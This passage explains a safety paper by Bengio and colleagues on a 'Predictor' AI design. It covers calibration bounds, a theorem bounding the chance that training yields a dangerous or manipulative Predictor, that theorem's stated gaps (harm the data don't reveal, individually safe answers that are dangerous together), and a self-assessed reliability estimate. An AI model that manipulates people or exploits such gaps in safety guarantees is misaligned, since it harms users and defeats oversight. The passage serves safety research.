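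The strongest result about the Predictor's accuracy limits its overconfidence. It implies, for example, that with enough computing power the Predictor will almost never give more than 95% to a statement whose posterior probability is below 90%. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask, and the result follows from that assumption in a few lines. The paper lists how to approximate the posterior efficiently, with calibrated uncertainty, as an open problem.

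Its main safety theorem concerns manipulation and similar dangers, and has the form

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training does not reward coordinating them. They have not established this for any specific harm. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but could not by themselves confirm that it is right.

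The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, so a Predictor can count as safe and still cause harm that the data don't reveal. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. With the scaffold, many answers that are each safe enough to release could together be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues assume that the combined risk stays within an acceptable limit. They also specify what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm.

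The design includes something close to a reliability estimate. The Predictor can assign a probability to "the posterior probability of X is below 30%", because this is a mathematical statement with a definite answer. If it assigns 50%, it has not done enough computation to determine whether the posterior is above or below 30%. This measures how far the Predictor's answer may be from the ideal calculation, without requiring the Predictor to represent itself as the source of the answer. It does not measure how far the ideal calculation is from the truth, which people can check only against outcomes. For future work, Bengio and colleagues suggest an explicit estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates, so that the scaffold could be more cautious when those estimates are less reliable.
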